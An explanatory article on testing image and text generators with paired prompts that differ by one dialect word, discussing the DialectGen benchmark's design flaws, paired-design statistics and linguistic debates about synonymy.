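# Measuring how generative models respond to a changed word: paired prompts and human verification

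## Paired prompts and the argument they support

A paired-prompt test measures how a generative model responds when one word of a prompt changes. A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text, images or video to produce new material of the same kind, and a prompt is the written request a person gives it. The researcher writes two prompts that are identical except for one word, choosing two words with the same meaning, then runs the model on both and compares the results.

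One such prompt pair is "a man selling eggplant" and "a man selling brinjal". Brinjal is the Indian English word for eggplant, so both prompts call for the same picture. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tried the pair on image generators in *DialectGen*. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, struggled to draw the right scene for "brinjal". After one kind of retraining meant to help, it sometimes drew a man selling purple pastries, or a man in a purple shirt holding vegetables. FLUX.1, a model from 2024, drew people with darker skin for "brinjal" and smarter, more decorated settings for "eggplant". Zhou and colleagues noticed this while looking at the pictures and did not measure it systematically.

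A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or a social group. British English, Indian English and African American English are dialects, and so is Standard American English (SAE). English-language studies of this kind use SAE as the baseline, but it is no more correct than the others. A dialect word is one that speakers of one variety use where the standard variety has another. Some dialect words, like "brinjal", are ones most outsiders don't know. Others are familiar words with an extra meaning, such as "whip" for a car in African American English.

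A model is robust to wording if its output stays equally good when a request changes in form but not in meaning. Many models are not robust even when no dialect is involved. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in the questions of three standard tests and gave both versions to 23 text models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Rearranging the sentences while keeping the words lowered it by only 1.64 points. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU.

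### From minimal pairs to prompt pairs

Paired prompts derive from the minimal pair in linguistics. "Let" and "lit" differ only in their vowel and mean different things, so English speakers must distinguish those two vowels. Linguists studying an unfamiliar language would swap one sound at a time to learn which sounds its speakers distinguish.

Researchers later applied the idea to grammar tests for language models, which assign probabilities to text. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The sentences were generated from templates and are sometimes silly ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but Warstadt and colleagues argued that this does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally silly and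 any difference in probability must come from the grammar. Paired prompts rely on the same reasoning, that whatever the two prompts share cannot explain a difference between the responses.

Tang and Qu (2026) report in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* that grammar tests of this type now exist for more than a hundred languages. They identify the weak point as the label that marks one sentence in each pair as acceptable. In 19 of 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about twenty people, no majority preferred the sentence labeled acceptable.

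A good model should treat the two halves of a prompt pair the same way, whereas in BLiMP it should distinguish between the two sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction for language software in general. A directional test makes a change that should push the output a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing the name of a city in the complaint, which the program should still classify as negative. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped synonyms into pairs of real questions, two models that classify whether questions are duplicates changed their output in about 13% of cases. A prompt pair is an invariance test for a model that generates text, images or video.

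Testing an image generator with paired prompts involves two complications that BLiMP avoids. BLiMP uses probabilities taken directly from the language model, which are the same every time. An image generator produces a different picture on each run, and a person or a program then has to judge the picture. Both the randomness and the judging can produce a difference between the two prompts' results that the changed word did not cause.

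### What pairing buys

Matching prompts word for word, except for the changed word, rules out other differences between the prompts as explanations for a gap in a model's performance. This includes differences nobody thought of. If a researcher instead collected 100 prompts written by Americans and 100 written by Indians, and a model did worse on the Indian set, the cause might be that the Indian prompts were longer, described busier scenes, or asked for things that are hard to draw whatever they are called.

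Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. *Paired design* is the statistician's name for running both conditions on the same items and comparing the outcomes item by item, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it for comparing two systems on one set of tasks. The arithmetic is the same for one model and two wordings. If x is the score for the standard prompt and y the score for its dialect twin, the variance of the difference is

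Var(x − y) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when prompts that are hard in one wording are also hard in the other. It is zero when the two sets of prompts are unrelated.

An invented example shows how much pairing can reduce noise. Scores run from 0 to 100 with a variance of 400 in each wording, and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the difference is 800 for unrelated prompts and 800 − 480 = 320 for pairs. With 100 prompts on each side, the standard error (the typical amount by which the measured average difference misses the true one) is about 2.8 points without pairing and 1.8 with it. A true drop of four points would be hard to tell from noise without pairing but fairly visible with it.

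*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain "free" because it takes no extra testing, only the right calculation. The size of the gain varies a good deal. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports it for models tested on inputs and on altered copies of them. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduces the standard error by about 40%. On the most severely altered copies, the gain was below 10% because the models' results hardly varied from item to item. The gain would also be small for a dialect word that ruins nearly every picture, but a drop that large is easy to detect without pairing.

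Item-by-item differences are also worth keeping because they show how a drop is spread across the words. An average drop of ten points across a hundred dialect words could mean that every word lowered the score by about ten points, or that ten words ruined their pictures completely while ninety did no harm. The averages are the same in both cases, but a list of differences lets the researcher distinguish them, find the ten words, and check whether something is wrong with their pairs.

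### DialectGen

The largest example is DialectGen, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for image and video generators built by Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. It covers Standard American English (SAE) and African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Dialect speakers helped to collect and check its 4,200 main prompts, which form 2,100 pairs of one SAE prompt and one dialect prompt. Another 432 prompts use an ambiguous dialect word in its standard sense ("a leather whip on a table"), to test whether teaching a model the dialect meaning damages its handling of the standard one. The group ran twelve image models and five video models, and reported that scores dropped on dialect prompts by up to 38.63% for the image models and 48.17% for the video models. The models came out between July 2022 and April 2025, so the scores describe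 an earlier generation of systems, but the same test can be run on newer ones.

### The argument in six premises

A study of this kind starts from a gap between two scores and ends with a claim about a word. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The two prompts differ in one word and in nothing else.
2. The two words mean the same thing in this sentence.
3. Neither prompt has another reasonable reading.
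4. The scoring is fair to both outputs and measures both against that one meaning.
5. The difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.
6. The difference comes from the property of the word that the study names, for example that it is a dialect word.

Therefore the word caused the difference, and for the reason that the study gives.

The first five premises support the useful conclusion that swapping "eggplant" for "brinjal" lowered the score. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model does worse *because* the word is Indian English, which also requires the sixth premise. Each premise can fail while the other five look fine.

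The public DialectGen data pairs "a guy holla at his homie" with "a guy holler at his close friend", changing two words at once. If the picture for the dialect prompt shows a man shouting at nobody, either "holla" or "homie" could be the cause, and there is no way to tell which from this pair. The data file lists the item under "holla" and counts one dialect word in it, so a table of results by word would attribute the whole loss to "holla".

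Swapping in a synonym can change a prompt's meaning even when the swap looks harmless. "Crew" is a fair match for "friends" in "me and my crew", but the data also pair "me and my large crew" with "me and my large friends". A large crew is many people, while large friends are big people. A generator that draws a dozen friends of ordinary size has interpreted "crew" correctly but will lose marks. The same problem can occur in text. In one test item from Kostić and colleagues, the synonym program turned "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, into "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of anything. Some of their 7.72-point drop may therefore come from damaged questions, and the average alone cannot show how much.

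A low score is harder to interpret when the prompt also makes sense in standard English. "Bags of dough" can mean bags of money or bags of bread dough. A model that draws bread dough has given a sensible answer to the prompt as written, but it fails when judged against "bags of money". "A man driving his whip" avoids this problem because nobody drives a leather whip. It is reasonable to complain that a model which always picks the standard reading lets dialect speakers down, but such a model may still know the dialect meaning. The score does not distinguish this preference from not knowing the word.

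An automatic scorer, meaning a model or formula that rates how well an output fits a text, can create a gap between paired prompts even when the generator draws both correctly. If the word "brinjal" was rare in the scorer's training data, the scorer may give a low score to a correct picture of "a man selling brinjal". The usual remedy is to score both pictures against the standard prompt, "a man selling eggplant". This assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing. If "large crew" and "large friends" describe different pictures, scoring both against "large friends" builds that mistaken assumption into every result.

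Chance is a particular problem with images. A generator starts from random noise, set by a number called the seed, so two runs of the same prompt with different seeds give different pictures and different scores. In one of them, the eggplants may have ended up outside the frame. Fixing the seed does not solve this. According to *AtelierEval* (2026), small changes of wording that keep the meaning can substantially rearrange a picture even under the same seed, and most commercial image models do not let users set the seed. One picture per prompt is therefore very little evidence. Zhou and colleagues averaged over several images for each prompt. A study can also add a control prompt to measure how far the score moves for reasons other than the one under study.

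A study can use a sound pair and find a real gap, yet name the wrong cause. "Brinjal" is a dialect word, but it is also rare in most collections of English text. Models see rare words in fewer contexts and tend to split them into more fragments, so the gap may come from rarity rather than dialect. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt the BLiMP sentences with common, rare and very rare words. Every base model (a model without further training to follow instructions) gave steadily lower probability to sentences as their words got rarer, but accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between common and very rare words. Rarity can therefore affect one measure a great deal and another very little, and researchers can't assume in advance how much it affects a picture score.

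To test whether image generators do badly with dialect words because the words are rare, one could use a rare word that belongs to no dialect, comparing "an old horologe" with "an old clock", for example. If the generators did as badly with "horologe" as with "brinjal", that would suggest rarity is the cause. Dialect might still contribute indirectly, since a word can be rare in the training data because the people who use it wrote little of that data.

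## Changing one word and nothing else

The first premise is that the two prompts differ in one word and nothing else. Replacing "eggplant" with "brinjal" doesn't guarantee this, because a word brings other things with it, such as an article, an ending, and the phrases it usually appears in. Whoever writes the rest of the sentence also probably has one of the two words in mind.

### Building the DialectGen pairs

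Zhou and colleagues collected 1,126 dialect words, with definitions and example uses, from the regional entries of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the *Dictionary of American Regional English*, and dictionaries of Singaporean, Indian and African American English. They removed by hand words that might be derogatory and words for things that have no SAE name. They then read the definition of each remaining word and picked an SAE word with the same meaning, such as "sneakers" for "kicks" and "bathroom" for "loo".

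The group excluded dialect words that had no SAE equivalent, since they could not be paired. The benchmark therefore covers only part of each dialect's vocabulary, and perhaps not the most distinctive part. The public data mostly contain six short pairs and six long pairs per word, or 24 prompts. At that rate, the 6,552 prompts the group generated would come from 273 words, about a quarter of those it collected.

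GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote prompts for each SAE word. The group told it to describe a visual scene in which the word named the central object, that object's main action, or one of its prominent features. They asked for concise prompts, generally of six words or fewer ("a spacious bathroom"), and detailed prompts of nine or more ("a clean and tidy bathroom with shiny blue wall tiles"). Finally, the group replaced the SAE word with the dialect word, so "a spacious bathroom" became "a spacious loo". Dialect speakers later rejected 35.9% of the prompts.

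Giving the word a central role makes the test sensitive. If the whole picture should show a loo, a generator that can't interpret "loo" will fail visibly. But people also use dialect words in passing, and a generator's performance would probably drop less on those requests than the DialectGen figures suggest.

Every model's score dropped more on the concise prompts than on the detailed ones. Zhou and colleagues report the drop from the standard to the dialect prompt as a percentage of the standard score. On VQAScore, an automatic scorer, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score dropped by 27.06% on concise prompts and 16.17% on detailed ones. For gpt-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the drops were 19.18% and 10.97%.

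The group's explanation is that a longer prompt gives the model more clues to an unknown word's meaning. That is plausible, but a longer prompt may also just contain more that the model can get right without knowing the word. Given "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral", a generator can earn credit for the aquarium and the coral even if it has no idea that a sotong is a squid. "A sotong on a counter" offers little besides the sotong to get right. Because the two sets of prompts describe different scenes, comparing them can't separate these explanations. Asking raters only whether each picture from both sets shows a squid could.

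### What else moves with the word

The most trivial side effect of replacing a word is a change of article, as when "a flat to rent" has to become "an apartment to rent". This probably affects few pictures. A change in number can matter more. *DialectGen* pairs "golden grills" with "golden dental jewelry", since grills are decorative covers for the teeth in African American English. The dialect prompt is plural, but "jewelry" could mean one piece or several.

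Verbs are less consistent. The Singaporean word "makan" means "eat", and the data pair "people makan" with "people eating", which drops the "-ing". The data keep the ending for "mug", which means "study" in Singapore, and pair "a man mugging for finals" with "a man studying for finals". Singaporean speakers often leave verbs without endings, so "people makan" may be what one of them would write, but the pair still differs in grammar as well as in the word.

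Replacing a word with its equivalent can produce an unnatural phrase. One pair changes "a round football" to "a round soccer ball", adding a word, but another changes "a football with black spots" to "a soccer with black spots". A third changes "a petrol station" to "a gasoline station", though nearly all Americans would say "gas station". In the last two pairs, the odder wording is in the standard prompt. Both pictures are scored against that prompt, so the wording can distort both scores.

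In some pairs, the standard prompt describes what the dialect term means. "Kiasu" is a Singaporean word for a grasping, competitive fear of missing out. "A kiasu businessman" has three words, and its partner, "a businessman with a grasping and selfish attitude", has eight, even though the pair is in the concise set. "Killer litter" was paired with "litter thrown from a high-rise building". The fried noodle dish "char kway teow" was paired with "stir-fried rice noodles", although it arguably belongs with the words the group meant to remove for having no SAE equivalent.

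Two terms of equal length can still differ in how much they describe the object. "Ang pow" and "red packet" have two words each, but a generator that had never come across either could still get something red and packet-like from "red packet", and not from "ang pow". Similarly, the Indian English "dicky" is paired with "car trunk", which contains the word "car", whereas both terms in the British pair, "car boot" and "car trunk", contain it. Some of the loss on "dicky" may therefore come from losing the word "car". This could explain only a small part of the difference between the two dialects, since Stable Diffusion 1.5's performance dropped by 42.15% on concise Indian English prompts and by 8.66% on British ones.

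Some pairs also contain mistakes. One matches "teh tarik on a table" with "milk tea on a counter", so a generator that follows the dialect prompt and draws a table will lose marks for the missing counter. Another dialect prompt misspells "agarbatti", the Indian English word for incense, as "abarbatti", so any failure there might be due to the misspelling.

Most of the pairs are clean swaps, such as "a purple jumper" and "a purple sweater", and scattered mistakes can't explain average drops of around 30%. The mistakes would distort a table of results by word more, because each word's score rests on about a dozen pairs. A short program could find many of them by deleting the listed dialect word from one prompt and the listed SAE word from the other, then flagging every pair whose remaining text differs by more than "a" and "an". It would catch the table and the counter, the misspelled incense,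 and the "homie" that was added along with "holla". It would miss "my large crew" and "my large friends", because those prompts differ only in the listed words.

Faults like these are common in published sets of contrasting items. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, which asks a model to choose between a true and a false answer. In many pairs, features of the wording gave away the true answer. After the group removed those pairs, 476 of the 790 remained.

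In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, four benchmarks that use pairs of contrasting sentences to measure stereotyping in language software. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions. DialectGen is clearer, since Zhou and colleagues define the drop with a formula and list the conditions a pair must meet. But it also relies on an unstated assumption, that the sentence around the word is neutral between the two wordings.

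### Who the sentence was for

Zhou and colleagues describe a procedure in which GPT-4o writes a sentence for the SAE word, and the dialect word then replaces it. The sentence may therefore suit the SAE word better. For example, the data pair "an indoor festival" with "an indoor yatra", but a yatra is usually a procession or pilgrimage, so the dialect prompt is odd even to someone who knows the word. If the generator does badly on it, the cause could be the odd phrasing, the unfamiliar word, or both.

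Yet some sentences in the data seem to have been written for the dialect word. One standard prompt is "french fries from a chippy", and a chippy is a British fish-and-chip shop. Another describes saving a cafe table with a packet of tissues, as people do in Singapore, where the verb for this is "chope". "My large crew" sounds natural, while "my large friends" does not. In these pairs the SAE prompt is the awkward one, which would make the drop look smaller than it should. The data don't record which word each sentence started from, which leaves no way to measure from them how much the direction of substitution matters.

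A better design would write half of the sentences from each side. Dialect speakers could compose sentences around the dialect word, and the researchers would then put in the SAE word. Suppose that the changed word itself lowers the score by w points, and that a poorly fitting sentence costs f points to whichever word it was not made for. The drop will then be

w + f in pairs composed for the SAE word, and w − f in pairs composed for the dialect word.

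The average of the two drops is w, and half the difference between them is f. If the drops were 28 and 20 points, the word would account for 24 points and the misfit for 4. This assumes that a poor fit lowers the score equally for both wordings, which may be false. Even without that assumption, similar drops in both halves would remove most of the worry about fit, and a large difference would show that the sentences need checking.

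### Changing the grammar, or several words

Zhou and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on what happens when more than one word changes. The first used 300 SAE prompts and three image generators. The group changed the grammar with the program from *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which rewrites SAE sentences by applying the grammatical rules of a chosen dialect, here African American English. They also tested the dialect words alone, and the two changes together. These are the VQAScores, out of 100:

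| Model | Standard prompt | Dialect grammar | Dialect word | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mini | 75.63 | 74.72 | 51.92 | 51.26 |
| FLUX.1 | 82.94 | 82.40 | 61.88 | 61.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85.18 | 83.91 | 65.37 | 63.80 |

Dialect grammar alone lowered the scores by 0.65% to 1.49%, and the dialect words lowered them by 23.26% to 31.35%. The group tested all four combinations, and dialect grammar doesn't seem to do more harm once a dialect word is present. Changing the grammar lowered the scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points whether or not the word had changed too. This gives some reassurance that in pairs like "people makan", where an ending disappears along with the word, the lost ending has little effect on the score.

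The group suggests that image generators are insensitive to grammar because many of them process prompts with encoders similar to CLIP, a model that links text to images. These encoders respond mostly to which words are present and much less to their order. This can't be the whole explanation, since DALL-E Mini uses a different kind of encoder.

Most of the examples that Zhou and colleagues give of African American English grammar are not very convincing. "There ain't no food on the table" is fine, but "A fish big and fresh", for "a big and fresh fish", is not a pattern the dialect is known for. "Mom brin rice give me", for "Mom brought rice to me", resembles the chained verbs of some creoles and of Singaporean English. "A chair can be folded", for "a chair that can be folded", turns a description of an object into a complete sentence of standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in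 LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates features that linguists regularly report, such as leaving out "is" ("She always studying") and using "be" for habits ("She always be studying"). Neither feature appears in the DialectGen examples. Only the examples may be wrong, and the 300 prompts may have followed suitable rules.

A more serious doubt is how many of those prompts changed at all. A prompt like "brand new sneakers" has no verb, so rules about verbs don't change it. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 prompts changed. If the rules changed one prompt in ten, and each changed prompt lost 10% of its score, the average drop would be 1%, which is about what the group found. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving unchanged questions out of their main comparison. This mattered because the Chicano English rules changed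 only 3,656 of the 9,348 questions in one of their tests.

The other experiment used 100 new Indian English pairs. Each standard prompt contained two or three words with a dialect equivalent, and the group replaced one of these words, then all of them.

| Model | Standard prompt | One dialect word | Two or three dialect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mini | 72.39 | 48.65 (−32.8%) | 32.47 (−55.1%) |
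| FLUX.1 | 83.04 | 54.81 (−34.0%) | 38.90 (−53.2%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 88.73 | 56.21 (−36.7%) | 37.62 (−57.6%) |

*DialectGen* gives FLUX.1's larger drop as 46.26%, but the scores beside it work out to 53.2%.

With one dialect word, each model kept roughly two thirds of its standard score. If a second word took away the same share of what remained, the model would keep about 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45 of the original, a drop of 55%. The measured drops are close to that, although some prompts had three dialect words and might have been expected to lose more. So each further dialect word lowers the score again, but by fewer points than the one before.

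This suggests how much an accidental second word change could distort a result. If "a guy holla at his homie" behaves like these prompts, the loss listed under "holla" could be well over 1.5 times the loss that "holla" alone would cause. Testing "a guy holla at his close friend" and "a guy holler at his homie" alongside the two original prompts would show the effect of each word separately.

The result also shows a weakness of changing only one word. A speaker of Indian English may use several dialect words in the same prompt, so a one-word test probably understates how badly the generator serves that person.

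### Rewriting the whole prompt

Several studies of text models make larger changes to prompts to better match how people write. Grammar appears to matter more for these models than for image generators. Pan and colleagues used the Multi-VALUE program to rewrite questions from three standard tests and gave them to three language models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from real Google users, accuracy was 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points lower on the African American English versions.

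Rule-based conversion changes many things at once, but a researcher can list every change. *Multi-VALUE* takes its rules for 50 dialects from the linguistics literature, and native speakers checked them. It reports that models' scores on the converted text predict their scores on human-translated text. The drawback is that people don't speak by applying a fixed list of rules. By default, the program also applies uncommon features more often than speakers do, to stress-test models.

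Pan and colleagues recovered much of the precision of a paired test by applying one grammatical rule at a time. The three rules that mattered most were using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a lot of people here"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". Where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss in accuracy from the full dialect conversion. The group measured this on questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. Accuracy on such questions can only stay the same or fall, so the measured drops are probably too large. The ranking of the rules is less open to this objection.

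People can also do the rewriting. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems in standard English, each with a version that people wrote in African American English. Models did worse on the dialect versions. Performance fell less when the researchers instead changed the standard problems by applying rules or adding individual dialect features. Human writers evidently add something that the rules leave out, including, according to the researchers, conversational habits.

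Human writers are a good choice if the question is how well a model serves speakers of a dialect, but using them makes it harder to learn why the model did worse. A person who rewrites a math problem may also change its length, the order of the facts, or the clarity of the question, and any of these could lower the score. To separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of rewriting, a study could ask SAE speakers to reword the same problems and measure how much the score drops.

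Language models make rewriting easy, but they add changes that are even harder to trace. Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, had GPT-4o translate questions from twelve tests into five dialects, giving it three example sentences per dialect. They then discarded translations that were too similar to the original, using a cutoff of 0.7 on BLEU, which compares the word sequences in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one word in the middle of a twenty-word question gives a BLEU score of about 0.86, so the filter would discard the pairs that a one-word test depends on. It also selects for large changes, so the remaining questions may be harder for a model than what dialect speakers typically write.

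The results are hard to explain by dialect alone. The language model DeepSeek-v3 lost about one percentage point on the African American English version of BoolQ. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy fell from 81.69% to 54.83%. The drop was nearly the same in three other dialects and a little smaller in Indian English. WSC questions depend on exact wording, so a translator who rephrases the words around a pronoun can easily change the answer or make it unclear. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations at an average of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness to the original, but a high average over a small sample can miss problems in a single test.

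Control prompts can remove some of this uncertainty. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested email assistants with requests that a language model had rewritten in various styles, such as indirect or wordy. As controls, they included plain rewrites that changed the wording without adding a style. On ToolTalk, a test of whether an assistant uses the right software tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra completed 52.7% of the conversations with the original requests. Plain, direct rewrites lowered that rate by 2.0 percentage points and indirect ones by 22.4, so little of the larger loss came from rewording alone.

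The same study used Multi-VALUE's rules to produce four dialect versions of each request. Indian English lowered success on ToolTalk by 14.7 points, Singaporean English by 8.7 and Nigerian English by 6.8, while Black South African English made no difference. Deliberate grammatical errors that belong to no dialect lowered success by 9.3 points, more than any dialect except Indian English. Much of the apparent dialect effect on this test could therefore be a reaction to unusual grammar of any kind.

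## When two words mean the same

A prompt pair that differs by only one word is still useless if the new word changes the request. The second premise therefore requires the two words to mean the same thing in their sentence. This requirement can be loose or strict.

Two expressions have the same reference when they pick out the same thing on a particular occasion. If a squid is lying on a counter, "the squid on the counter" and "the animal on the counter" both refer to it. But "animal" can't replace "squid" in a prompt, because a generator could then correctly draw a cat.

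Two words have the same truth conditions when swapping them never turns a true statement into a false one. "There is a sotong on the counter" is true exactly when "there is a squid on the counter" is true, so any picture that fits one sentence fits the other. Linguists call such words cognitive synonyms, and *Cognitive Synonymy* gives an overview of them.

Words with the same truth conditions can still differ in connotation (the feelings and associations a word evokes) and register (how formal it is). hellog (2018), a blog on the history of English, gives the example of "begin" and "commence", which differ in register.

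Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, reserve the term "absolute synonyms" for words that can replace each other in any context without changing the truth, effect or meaning of what someone says. Hardly any exist. Edmonds and Hirst quote the linguist Alan Cruse, who wrote that "natural languages abhor absolute synonyms just as nature abhors a vacuum". If two words were absolute synonyms, one would fall out of use or take on a new shade of meaning. Most of what people call synonyms are near-synonyms. These are very close in meaning, but in most contexts replacing one with the other changes something.

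Edmonds and Hirst sort the differences between near-synonyms into four groups. The words may describe slightly different things (“woods” are usually smaller and less wild than a “forest”). They may differ in style (“drunk” and “inebriated”) or in the attitude they express (“skinny” and “slim”). They may also combine with different words (people and cattle both “die”, but cattle don't “pass away”).

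Dialect pairs come closer to absolute synonymy than most. Edmonds and Hirst think that if there are any absolute synonyms, they are mostly dialect words and technical terms, such as American "underwear" and British "pants". This makes sense, because mostly different people say "brinjal" and "eggplant", so neither word displaces the other. But Edmonds and Hirst point out that swapping such words still changes the style. A dialect test depends on that difference, because it could not measure a response to Indian English if "brinjal" had exactly the same associations as "eggplant".

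### What pictures and texts require

In an image test, the two prompts should allow the same pictures. This mostly depends on truth conditions, but only differences that a picture can show matter, and these can include differences in connotation. "Skinny" and "slim" are true of many of the same men, but an illustrator could reasonably draw a bonier man for "skinny".

A generator also has to pick one of the objects that fit a word, and it usually draws a typical one. If speakers of two dialects have different typical examples in mind, two words with identical truth conditions can still call for different pictures.

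In a text test, changing a word must preserve the truth conditions of the whole question, because the right answer depends on them. Text questions also use words in ways that picture prompts seldom do. A word can be part of a name, so "the White House" can't be replaced with "the Pale House". A question can also be about the word itself. Replacing "eggplant" with "brinjal" changes the answer to a question about the number of letters from eight to seven, although the plant is the same.

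How much register matters depends on the task. The right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't change with the formality of the wording. But if someone asks in casual language for help with a letter, a model may reasonably reply more casually than it would to a formal request, so a difference between the two replies isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

### Alternate ways of saying the same thing

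Sociolinguists, who study how language varies with social life, argued over this problem in the 1970s. William Labov, a founder of the field, counted how often different groups of speakers chose each of several variants, which he defined as alternate ways of saying "the same" thing. This definition works well for sounds, since a New Yorker can pronounce or drop the "r" in "fourth floor" without changing the meaning. Cornips and Gregersen (2016), in *The impact of Labov's contribution to general linguistic theory*, call the requirement that variants mean the same thing the Synonymy Principle, and consider it highly debatable whether it can be extended unchanged to grammar and meaning.

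Lavandera (1978) raised the classic objection in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*. A single sound has no meaning of its own, but a word, an ending or a grammatical construction does. Her main case was the choice between verb forms in Spanish "if" sentences, which in her view differed in meaning. If she is right, counts of these forms can mislead, because one social group may use a form more often than another when its members more often have occasion to say what it means.

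Labov replied the same year, and *Constraints on the agentless passive* (Weiner and Labov, 1983) later set out the position in detail. It limited "meaning" to the state of affairs that a sentence describes. When thieves broke into a liquor closet in their building, Weiner asked people at the scene what had happened. Five gave answers like "The liquor closet got broken into" and five gave answers like "They broke into the liquor closet", which differ in emphasis but describe the same burglary.

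Weiner and Labov agreed that no two words are exact synonyms if every possible context counts. In practice, they argued, speakers swap words to vary their style, expecting that differences that matter in other contexts won't matter in the current one. In one of their examples, though, context does bring out a difference between "got" and "was". People were equally likely to think that a man had caused his own arrest whether they heard "He got arrested" or "He was arrested". When the sentences ended with "to test the law", people drew that conclusion much more often from "got".

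The dispute is unresolved. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, replied to both Lavandera and Labov that no existing theory was developed enough to deal with variation in grammar. In *Some parallels, accidental and expected* (2017), Labov acknowledged that Lavandera's objection had arisen at every step in the study of grammatical variation. But he also cited work by Shana Poplack and Nathalie Dion, who found that linguists and grammarians had drawn distinctions in meaning that speakers don't observe in use. A subtle distinction in a usage guide is therefore weak evidence that a prompt pair has failed.

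For prompt pairs, Lavandera's objection seems right as far as it goes. Words have meanings, so we can't assume that two of them are interchangeable the way two pronunciations of the same word are. Christensen and Jensen, in their introduction to *Explanations in Sociosyntactic Variation* (2022), describe several responses from sociolinguists. Some study only sounds and the few other variants that everyone accepts as synonymous. Others give up on equivalence and study how the differences in meaning are distributed. The most common remedy is to count variants only in contexts where they have the same function.

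That remedy suits paired prompts, which is why the second premise ends with "in this sentence". Zhou and colleagues had dialect speakers judge the *DialectGen* pairs sentence by sentence. But they used the same SAE equivalent in all of a dialect word's prompts, so a poor choice that the judges missed would affect a dozen pairs.

Weiner and Labov could also observe people in one community using both constructions for the same event. Such evidence is scarce for dialect words, because few people switch freely between "brinjal" and "eggplant". Researchers therefore have to depend on the judgment of people who know both words, and outsiders can misjudge sameness badly. Cornips and Gregersen recount how white listeners took the African American English sentence "She BIN married", with a stressed "been", to mean "She's been married". Of 25 African American respondents, 23 rejected that reading and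 gave meanings such as that she has been married for a long time and still is. If a researcher paired the two sentences and asked a language model whether the woman is still married, a model that interpreted the dialect correctly would answer "yes", and the researcher might mark it wrong.

*The meanings of social meaning* explains that, for Labov, a choice between variants can convey something about the speaker because the variants have the same truth conditions. This helps to interpret the pictures in which FLUX.1 gave people darker skin when the prompt contained "brinjal". The prompt describes a man selling a vegetable and implies nothing about his skin. The model probably learned to associate the word with the people who use it. A score for how well the picture shows a man selling eggplant would not reflect the change in skin color.

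### Hard cases

"Brinjal" and "eggplant" name the same species, so they have the same reference and the same truth conditions, but their typical examples may differ. American supermarkets mostly sell a large, dark purple eggplant, while Indian markets also sell many small, round, green or striped ones. A picture of a man with a basket of small striped brinjals fits both prompts, but an American rater might not recognize the vegetable. This difference probably does little to explain the pictures of purple pastries that Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes drew. It could matter for a model that knows the word "brinjal" well and draws what an Indian shopper would expect. A researcher could check by adding the prompt "a man selling small striped eggplants" and seeing whether its score is also low.

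"Ang pow" and "red packet" match less closely. In Singapore, both terms refer to the red envelope in which people give money at Chinese New Year and at weddings. Americans who know the custom would usually say "red envelope", and those who don't might take "red packet" to mean a ketchup packet. A generator can therefore satisfy the standard prompt with almost any small red package, while the dialect prompt calls for a particular one. *DialectGen* includes a picture in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large failed to draw an ang pow. That is a real failure, but the size of the drop from the standard prompt to the dialect prompt is less certain, because the standard prompt was easier to satisfy.

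*DialectGen* pairs the Chicano English word "carnal" with "brother". "Carnal" comes from Mexican Spanish slang and can also mean a close friend, much as "bro" does in English. This mostly doesn't matter in an image test, since two young men laughing on a porch could be brothers or friends, but it does matter in a text test. The answer to "Luis has three brothers and no sisters. How many children do his parents have?" is four. If "carnales" replaces "brothers", the answer may depend on whether the writer meant family.

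Zhou and colleagues were right to remove words that have no SAE equivalent, given the question they were asking. If a generator can draw an eggplant but not a brinjal, which is the same vegetable, the word must be the obstacle. If it fails to draw a dish that exists only in Singapore, it may never have learned what the dish looks like, and there is no familiar name to try instead.

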